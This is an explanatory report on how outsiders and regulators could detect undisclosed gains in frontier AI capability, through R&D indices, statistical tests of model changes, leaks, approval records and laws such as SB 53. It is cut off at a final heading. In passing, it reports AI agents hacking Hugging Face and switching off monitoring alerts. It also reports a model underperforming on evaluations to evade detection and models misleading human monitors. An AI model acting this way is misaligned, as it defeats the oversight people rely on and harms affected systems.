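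Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

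Anthropic's Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. Claude could rate its own work too generously. The written record could also mislead the rater, because an agent documents every step it takes, while a researcher may never write down the decisive idea. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's claim that other developers could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. A useful test would be to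 give outside researchers a sample of the same documents, with the names of the AI systems removed, and compare their ratings with Claude's.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the rise from 1% to 26% in six months could reflect only a modest improvement in Claude's capabilities, if many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February. A decision to supervise agents less closely could also have caused it. The index, much like OpenAI's spending chart, mixes what the models can do with what staff let them do.

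Ordinary office records can provide a partial check on this. OpenAI found that requests fell in one of its main internal channels for technical help as researchers turned to agents instead, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. People generally stop asking colleagues for help only if the alternative works. This evidence is modest, but OpenAI's employees weren't posting in the channel to influence a measure of AI progress.

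Anthropic also disclosed that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action first, analysing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. These figures are weak evidence of capability, but they show that Anthropic keeps a detailed record of what agents do on that platform. An outside reviewer could ask to see how the number of agents, the length of their tasks and the models they used changed from week to week.

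### Figures that developers could report regularly

Both companies decided for themselves what to measure and when to publish the results. Researchers have proposed standard figures that developers would report regularly, and some of these would have shown whether Willison's guess was right.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues, proposes tracking how a company distributes its compute, how researchers spend their time, and the *capital share* of research spending, the part spent on things like compute instead of salaries. It also proposes keeping *permission lists* of what AI systems may do inside the company. The paper recommends using several of these measures together, since each has weaknesses that another can offset. For example, a rise in capital share might mean only that chips became more expensive, but a real change in AI capabilities would be more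 likely if the company had also given its agents permission to start training runs on their own.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. They also suggest reporting roughly how many employees have access, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

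If Astra went from none of OpenAI's internal inference to 80% of it on 24 July, its average share would be about 21% for July and 80% for August, an increase that a regulator could hardly miss. But under Charnock and colleagues' broad definition, which includes public models, the share would be close to 100% whether researchers were using Astra or a model that anyone could buy. A better figure for finding undisclosed gains would be the share of internal inference that goes to model versions or setups that customers can't use.

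Developers have reasons to resist publishing such figures besides the fear of alerting rivals to a new training run. Usage details can reveal where in the training process a company relies on AI, or give competitors ideas for new uses. Figures on autonomy can attract unwelcome attention from the public and regulators, a risk that Charnock and colleagues admit they can't fully remove. Regular benchmarking takes work, and the best models may soon reach the top of the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues recommend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that some metrics could intrude on employees' privacy.

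A few innocuous percentages can also give away more than they seem to. OpenAI's figures for the week after 7 August imply that:

0.172 × other models = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra

Before the restrictions, the other models in OpenAI's analysis had about 2.9 times as much reinforcement learning compute as Astra. A competitor can work out that Astra's share was about a quarter then and about a tenth a week later.

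Charnock and colleagues propose several ways to reduce these risks, and the choice between them strongly affects detection. One is to publish normalised figures, for instance with January's value set to 100. This would hide OpenAI's actual spending but leave the jump in late July fully visible. Another is to tell regulators which models are related and publish that information after a short delay. A delay protects a company's plans better, but if it lasts until the model is released, the public learns nothing before then.

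*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies but make a sudden gain at one of them hard to identify. If one of five equally large developers quadrupled its internal inference and the others stayed the same, the total would rise by 60%, just as it would if all five grew by 60%. The paper's suggestions for this reporting include compute distribution and capital share, but it recommends lists of AI systems' permissions only for companies' own tracking. A government that followed this advice would learn that spending on AI research had risen, but not what the AI systems were now permitted to do.

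Without such reporting, outsiders have to estimate these figures from leaks. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute over several years. These estimates can show how a company divides its annual budget, but they are far too coarse to detect a change over three weeks.

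## Model changes that outsiders can detect

Anyone with an account on a public AI service can save its answers. If the developer replaces or alters the model, the answers usually change, so a user may notice without seeing internal records. But language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model rarely gives the same long answer twice. A user therefore has to compare many answers from before and after a suspected change.

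### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The user sends a fixed list of prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. If the model is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters), the reference can be the user's own copy. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the user has to use answers saved earlier from the same service.

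The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three positions out of four. Averaging over many pairs gives a distance between the two sets:

distance = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the old set match at 30% of positions on average, two from the new set match at 34%, and an old answer and a new one match at 25%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If the same model had written both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the *maximum mean discrepancy*.

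Chance alone will produce some distance between the two sets of answers. To estimate how much, the user can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the user counts the result as a change. When the model has not changed, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

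Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models, using 25 snippets of Wikipedia as prompts and collecting ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They altered the models by compressing them or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. The median detection rate was 77.4%. They also trained one model further on 1,000 examples, and after a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. The test worked even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were still from Wikipedia. Someone watching for an upgrade may therefore not need to guess which skill the developer has improved.

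In summer 2024, Liang and his colleagues tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. One of Perplexity's services differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. He and his colleagues disclose this interest in their paper and say that Together didn't see the results before publication.

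*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on resellers that claim to provide access to official models. One reseller's "GPT-5" answered differently from the official model on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove a service is genuine, because the test covers only the prompts the user tried.

### Testing every hour for 14 cents a year

A user who wants to know when a model changed has to keep testing it. At GPT-4.1's prices, running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year for each service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces this to $0.14.

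Their method uses services that return, with each token, the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers contain much more information than the token alone. The user sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the numbers. They vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the server processes other people's requests at the same time, so the test compares averages over several requests.

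The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. In 91.5% of cases, their test gave a higher score when comparing an original with an altered version than when comparing the original with itself. Gao and colleagues' test did so in 67% of cases. The new test could detect some models after only one step of extra training.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. Such frequent testing produces more false alarms, so they counted a change only if the score was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes but couldn't confirm them. Of the four companies they asked, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

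None of the 37 was at OpenAI, although the researchers monitored 19 of its services. One of these, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, showed no change between June and December 2025. That result was probably correct, but someone using the test to follow OpenAI's best system would have learned nothing about GPT-5, which OpenAI launched during those months.

Companies can also make these tests harder. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests.

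*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output tokens, not their probabilities. It searches for prompts to which the model has two equally likely first tokens. A small change in the model is enough to make one of them more likely, and the user can see this in the output. The method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier token-only methods and performs about as well as the best methods that use probabilities.

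A partial rollout is harder to detect. If a developer sends 5% of requests to a new model, an outsider who collects 250 answers will get only about 12 from it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) studies this problem for providers that mix in answers from a compressed model. Its test detects such mixtures better than earlier tests, but it requires a full copy of the original model, which outsiders don't have if the model is closed.

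### A change is not yet a gain

The distance between two sets of answers does not depend on which set came first, so an upgrade and its reversal would get the same score.

Many changes have nothing to do with improving the model. For example, a provider can save money by *quantizing* it, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for the parameters by three quarters. Quantization changes the model's answers and may make them slightly worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a test could detect quantization depended on the prompts and the model, and that detection was easier with larger models.

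Answers can also change because of new chips, new serving software or an edit to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably just a fix to the tokenizer, because the probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed.

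A large distance is not much better evidence of a gain than a small one. Gao and colleagues compared distances with differences in accuracy on a coding benchmark, and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the size of those differences and did not indicate which model was better.

Asking the model the same difficult questions before and after a change would show whether its score rose or fell. The test needs many questions because scores also vary by chance. If each answer were an independent draw from a model that gets 70% right, the scores from two runs of 100 questions would need to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions, about 4 points would be enough. Using the same questions both times reduces the noise, but small gains would still be easy to miss.

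Capability tests also miss many changes that the statistical tests detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored nearly the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. It makes sense to run a cheap statistical test continuously and a capability test after each alarm, which is roughly what Chauvin and colleagues suggest. They describe an earlier project, DailyBench, that instead ran benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

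Even a clear rise in the score may not mean that the developer's best system has become more capable. The developer may have improved the service's answers by raising the default amount of computation per answer to a level that users could already choose.

### Traces before a release

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public comparison site, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In spring 2024, a model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on one such site, Chatbot Arena. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May, one of its researchers confirmed that the chatbot had been a version of GPT-4o. These appearances are unusually informative because visitors can test the model themselves. But visitors can only guess who made the model until the developer confirms it, and a developer that enters a model is probably close to releasing it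 anyway.

Published code and website files can also reveal the name of a future product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, recalls that in 2018, Apple's website listed the names of new iPhones in a public file hours before their launch. The names were correct but revealed little about what the phones could do. A model name is even weaker evidence, since engineers may add a placeholder for a model that the company later abandons. Code can become public by accident, as Claude Code's source code did when Anthropic leaked it in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

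Internal documents can reveal much more. A few days before the Claude Code leak, two security researchers separately found a draft announcement of a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, which left nearly 3,000 unpublished files accessible without a login. The draft said training was complete and the model scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, on tests of coding, reasoning and cybersecurity. It also said the model was expensive to run and would go first to organisations working on cyber defence.

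Anthropic confirmed the essentials of the draft when Fortune asked, so the draft was reliable about the model's existence and release plans. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the model "the most capable we've built to date". But the draft's claims about capability were the company's own, in text meant to promote the model.

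Outsiders can't tell from these cases how often leaks happen, because they can't count the models that stayed secret. Leaks caused by mistakes in a website's settings are also too unpredictable to rely on.

### How Claude Mythos Preview came to light

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the announcement on 7 April, staff gained wide access to an early version of the model on 24 February, before the leak. A small group had already tested it during the 24-hour alignment check. Anthropic had previously let staff use a model as soon as its routine evaluations during training looked good enough.

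Outside companies also had access to the model before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that staff got access first and a small set of customers afterwards, but doesn't give a date for the customers. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an outsider's reconstruction, notes that Anthropic's announcement said many partners had used the model "for several weeks".

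| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who supplied the date | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 24 February | A small group of staff tests an early version for 24 hours | Anthropic, without an exact date | 7 April |
| 24 February | Staff gain wide access | Anthropic | 7 April |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Outside partners start using the model | Anthropic's announcement, without an exact date | Partly on 26 March, more fully on 7 April |
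| 26 March | Fortune reports the exposed draft and Anthropic confirms the model | Nolan | The same day |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and the partners who will use it | Anthropic | The same day |

Staff therefore had wide access for 30 days before the leak and 42 days before the announcement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the period of internal use as at least six weeks, which is consistent with the 42 days. Without the leak, the public would have learned of the model 12 days later.

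The leak revealed the model but not how Anthropic was using it. In the statement Fortune quoted, Anthropic mentioned tests by early-access customers, but not that its own staff had been using the model for a month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic also used the model to find thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

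Only the date of the leak comes from outside Anthropic. The outsider who reconstructed the timeline had to use the company's own documents to find out whether it had published its risk analysis late. If Anthropic had left 24 February out of the system card, outsiders would have had no obvious way to work out that date. It is also the date of an early version, so it doesn't show when the model reached the level described in April.

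Statistical tests of Anthropic's public services would not have detected the new model during those six weeks. They might have shown whether Opus 4.6 had changed, but no service open to ordinary customers ran the new model. Ordinary customers still couldn't use it after the announcement, because Anthropic restricted access to selected partners, roughly 50 at first. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

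A model used only by staff is harder for outsiders to detect because they can't send it prompts. Anthropic described such a model in a risk report in August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, and that Anthropic intends it for internal use only. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. Finding a similar model at a company that stayed silent, and whose documents didn't leak, would require evidence from inside the company, such as a jump in internal spending or a confidential report to a regulator.

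## Internal approval records and the reports that laws require

Managers usually have to approve a model even if only staff will use it. They decide how dangerous it is, who may use it and under what safeguards, and they write the decision down. These approval records are probably the most direct internal evidence of a capability gain, because they show what the developer believed its model could do, and when. Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report some of this information, though mostly in summary.

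### The approval trail

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two levels that a model can reach, High and, above it, Critical.

At OpenAI, the approval record starts with a risk classification. Staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections around the model and how well they work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, both reports inform deployment decisions, and OpenAI planned to publish them with each launch. That plan does not cover models that OpenAI never launches.

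The next record is permission for internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance, and a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee both have roles in the process. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model presumably has to pass before staff can use it. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview served much the same purpose.

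Someone who read only Anthropic's release decisions would not learn about Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Staff use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them.

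Exceptions can be as informative as approvals. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. A signed decision to use this option would suggest OpenAI had a high-risk model of its own and didn't want to wait for the usual safeguards. OpenAI also made many smaller decisions of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job which work could safely resume. A list of those decisions would show what OpenAI was working on and how risky it judged each job to be.

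These records mostly concern the use of a model that already exists. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Those documents would provide a dated record much closer to when a capability gain appears.

### Why a reclassification gives a better date

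A compute total measures how much work the chips did, while a reclassification records that a model has passed, or might pass, an ability test the developer defined beforehand. If staff gave an earlier version the same test, the gain must have come between the two tests.

The imaginary model b7 trained from 2 March to 1 April. Suppose a version saved on 15 March solved 3 of 20 hacking tasks, the finished model solved 14 of them on 8 April, and managers raised its risk level the next day. The compute log shows only that a 30-day job ended without an error. The approval record shows that the gain came after 15 March and included hacking, and that managers knew about it by 9 April. The approval record would show the same things if the gain had come from better tools or more computation per answer, which a compute log can easily miss.

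But risk levels are coarse. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026, and its later models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, improved without reaching the next level. The levels also cover only the three tracked areas, so a large gain in mathematics would not change a model's level in any of them.

The date on which a model's level is raised also depends on when somebody runs the test. Developers have a reason to test late, because raising the level can oblige them to pause work and pay for more monitoring. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working attack on a computer system. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught.

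Finally, the definitions can change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. If the new version changes the threshold for Critical, a reclassification in 2027 may not mean the same thing as one in 2026.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

The public knew about Astra before OpenAI reclassified it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced the previous Sunday that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 in tokens each. OpenAI had not yet told the public how good Astra was at hacking.

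It did so on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems
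- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

"Cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence and doesn't mean that Astra had crossed the threshold. Acting before the tests are complete is sensible when a model may be dangerous, but it means that 7 August is when OpenAI lost confidence that Astra was below the threshold, not when Astra crossed it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two previously unknown flaws.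 In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Its internal records would have filled several gaps in the public account:

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned at the time | What internal records could have added |
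|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Nothing | Which versions of Astra were in training, and which of them staff could use |
| 2 August | Astra had solved ten mathematical problems | Who approved that use, and on what test results |
| 3–6 August | Nothing | The first cyber scores, and who saw them |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Which results decided it, who disagreed, and which work stopped |
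| 1 September | Astra was at the Critical level | When each of the later tests took place |
| 3 September | Release had begun | Who accepted the remaining risk, and which safeguard tests had failed |

For hacking ability, the records might have given a regulator only a few days' extra warning, because OpenAI published its conclusion within about a day. Its later post dates the decision to 7 August instead of the night before. The difference hardly matters here, but it could where a law sets a deadline in hours, and a signed and timestamped record would show when the decision was made.

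The warning about Astra's general ability might have come weeks earlier. Training was under way on 20 July, and somebody must have let the model work on mathematics before 2 August. An approval for that work would have been much better evidence than the late-July rise in researchers' spending, which had several other possible explanations.

Approval records show when the developer learned of a gain. A reviewer would have to test saved versions of the model to find out when it acquired the ability. If a version from 20 July could already exploit most of the 20 flaws, Astra may have been at the Critical level for more than two weeks before OpenAI said so. OpenAI classified it promptly if the first version that could do this dates from early August.

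A separate question is whether OpenAI released Astra because its safeguards were ready or because the schedule was fixed. OpenAI's published evidence is favourable. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests and chose which to publish. The complete approval records would also include any results that nearly delayed the release.

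### When an approval is missing or disputed

A gap in the trail is hard to interpret, as two disputes from OpenAI's history illustrate. One is over whether a test of GPT-4 in India passed the company's deployment safety board, an internal body that was supposed to review models before outsiders used them. The other is over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, passed it. If an investigator looked for an approval and found none, there would be at least five possible explanations:

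- Nobody asked the board.
- The board agreed in a meeting or a message that nobody filed.
- Somebody decided that a small test, or a variant of an approved model, didn't need a review.
- An outside partner ran the test and has the paperwork.
- The test used a different model from the one that people assumed.

People can honestly remember such events differently, and general assurances don't help much. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, 2024). Whether or not that reply is fair as a defence, it couldn't establish what a board approved on a particular day.

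The best check on approval records is the deployment record. If it shows that users received the model before the board approved it, that would be good evidence that the procedure failed. It would not show that anyone meant to deceive the board, or that the model was unusually capable, because a company can skip the review of a minor update as easily as that of a major one. Even when an approval exists, the people who signed it may have seen only the favourable results.

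### What employees can add

Employees sometimes know things that no record contains, such as that managers ignored a warning or that a test result surprised everyone. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported concerns about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the companies were struggling to control systems more powerful than those on the market, and some of these systems had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop.

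OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company's stricter safety rules, already in force, might delay some launches. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Neither spokesperson, as reported by these outlets, denied that stronger internal models exist.

So many sources make it unlikely that the story is invented, but they may not be independent. Twenty people who attended the same internal presentation, for example, would all be reporting the same evidence. The articles that retell the Axios report, including Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, add no independent confirmation. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

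The lack of detail is a bigger problem for detecting a capability gain. The retellings leave out which versions the sources had used and when, so a reader can't tell whether the staff were describing something new or a model the public had already heard of, such as Model 2.

Anonymous testimony is more useful for finding records. A regulator who hears that "a model finished training in October and the research staff all have it" knows which approval record to request. This partly avoids Kwon and Casper's circular problem, since the regulator no longer has to guess that the model exists.

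Employees take a risk by speaking out, and the law protects only some of them. In 2024, several serving OpenAI employees endorsed the insiders' letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. The insiders also said that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. California's SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting danger, and from punishing those employees for doing so. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

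However, the law's text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), limits this protection in three ways:

- It covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs might know more about a new model but not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from an earlier draft.
- The employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Journalists are not on the list, so the law would not have protected staff for talking to Axios.
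- The report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. A secret improvement in a model's abilities is not necessarily either.

An older California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 leaves it in force. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, according to Kwon and Casper.

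### What the laws obtain

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law as they stood in January 2026, and found the same three gaps in all of them.

*Scope ambiguity* is uncertainty about when internal use triggers a duty. Both state laws expect developers to review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Staff could rely on a model for months before their employer decided that the use was extensive.

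*Static compliance* means that the rules require checks on a model at fixed points while the model keeps changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and changes it daily throughout February, but has nothing to disclose by March if it regards each change as too small to matter.

*Information asymmetry* means that regulators depend on developers to tell them what exists. Incident reports help, but they describe failures rather than the normal use that came before them, so regulators have little to compare an unusual event with.

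SB 53's reporting duties on internal use apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that they can file through a confidential portal. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials who need the information may see them.

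If a developer filed quarterly reports on 30 June and 30 September, the whole Astra episode, from the training in late July to the release in early September, would have fallen between them. The law mentions written updates "as appropriate", but leaves the developer a good deal of room to decide when an update is appropriate.

The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model that had become much better at AI research might not appear in a summary if its developer saw no such risk in it. Distilled models might also be left out if their own training stays below 10^26 FLOP.

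Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the incident could still qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported.

SB 53 would have required developers to reveal more if legislators had not cut parts of it to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the cuts, including independent audits from 2030 and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. Legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. Only the attorney general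 can sue to collect the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and it requires large developers to register with the state every two years. The state will learn from registration which companies to ask, but not what models they have.

Regulators can obtain more detail under the EU's Code of Practice, at least on paper. A developer that puts a high-risk general-purpose model on the market must give them a Model Report with detailed evaluation results. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This is in some tension with their point that EU law may treat a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system for the company's own use,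 which would bring most working internal models under the rules. The boundaries are untested. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both the EU Code and SB 53.

Illinois is due to add audits from 2028. An audit could go further than any of these reports, but only if the auditor can see the records behind the company's statements.

| Law or code | What it obtains about internal models | Does it reach raw logs? |
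|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | No, only summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | No, only summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | Description of safety processes; serious incident reports; detailed Model Report if the model counts as being on the market | Not routinely, though regulators can request further documents |
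| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's access |

The federal proposal that Kwon and Casper studied would let officials request code, training data and the model's parameters. Officials could then test the model themselves and learn more than they could from any log. But they could enforce the proposal only by prohibiting the model's release, which would not deter a company that plans to keep the model internal.

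An easier improvement would be to tie reports to events. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report argue that the deployment is safe. They designed the report to satisfy all three existing frameworks. These reports would give a regulator an approximate date for each gain, although the developer would still decide what counts as substantial.

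### California's subpoena to OpenAI

Authorities can demand records that the reporting laws don't cover. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September 2026 as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Seven weeks later he sued the company, which he accuses of stonewalling state investigations and endangering state and private computer systems (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

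The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. The article adds that OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions about at least 80 occasions on which the company admits losing control of agents. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, had notified the organisations affected, and would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, a state with legal powers and a known incident to ask about obtained hardly any internal records in seven weeks.

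The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Logs can serve as a warning only if someone reads them in time. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An inspector who relies on automatic records may therefore have to ask whether the models, as well as the staff, could have altered them.

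## What outside reviewers learned from internal logs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read far more of its internal records about the Hugging Face attack than California's attorney general says he obtained. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

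### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

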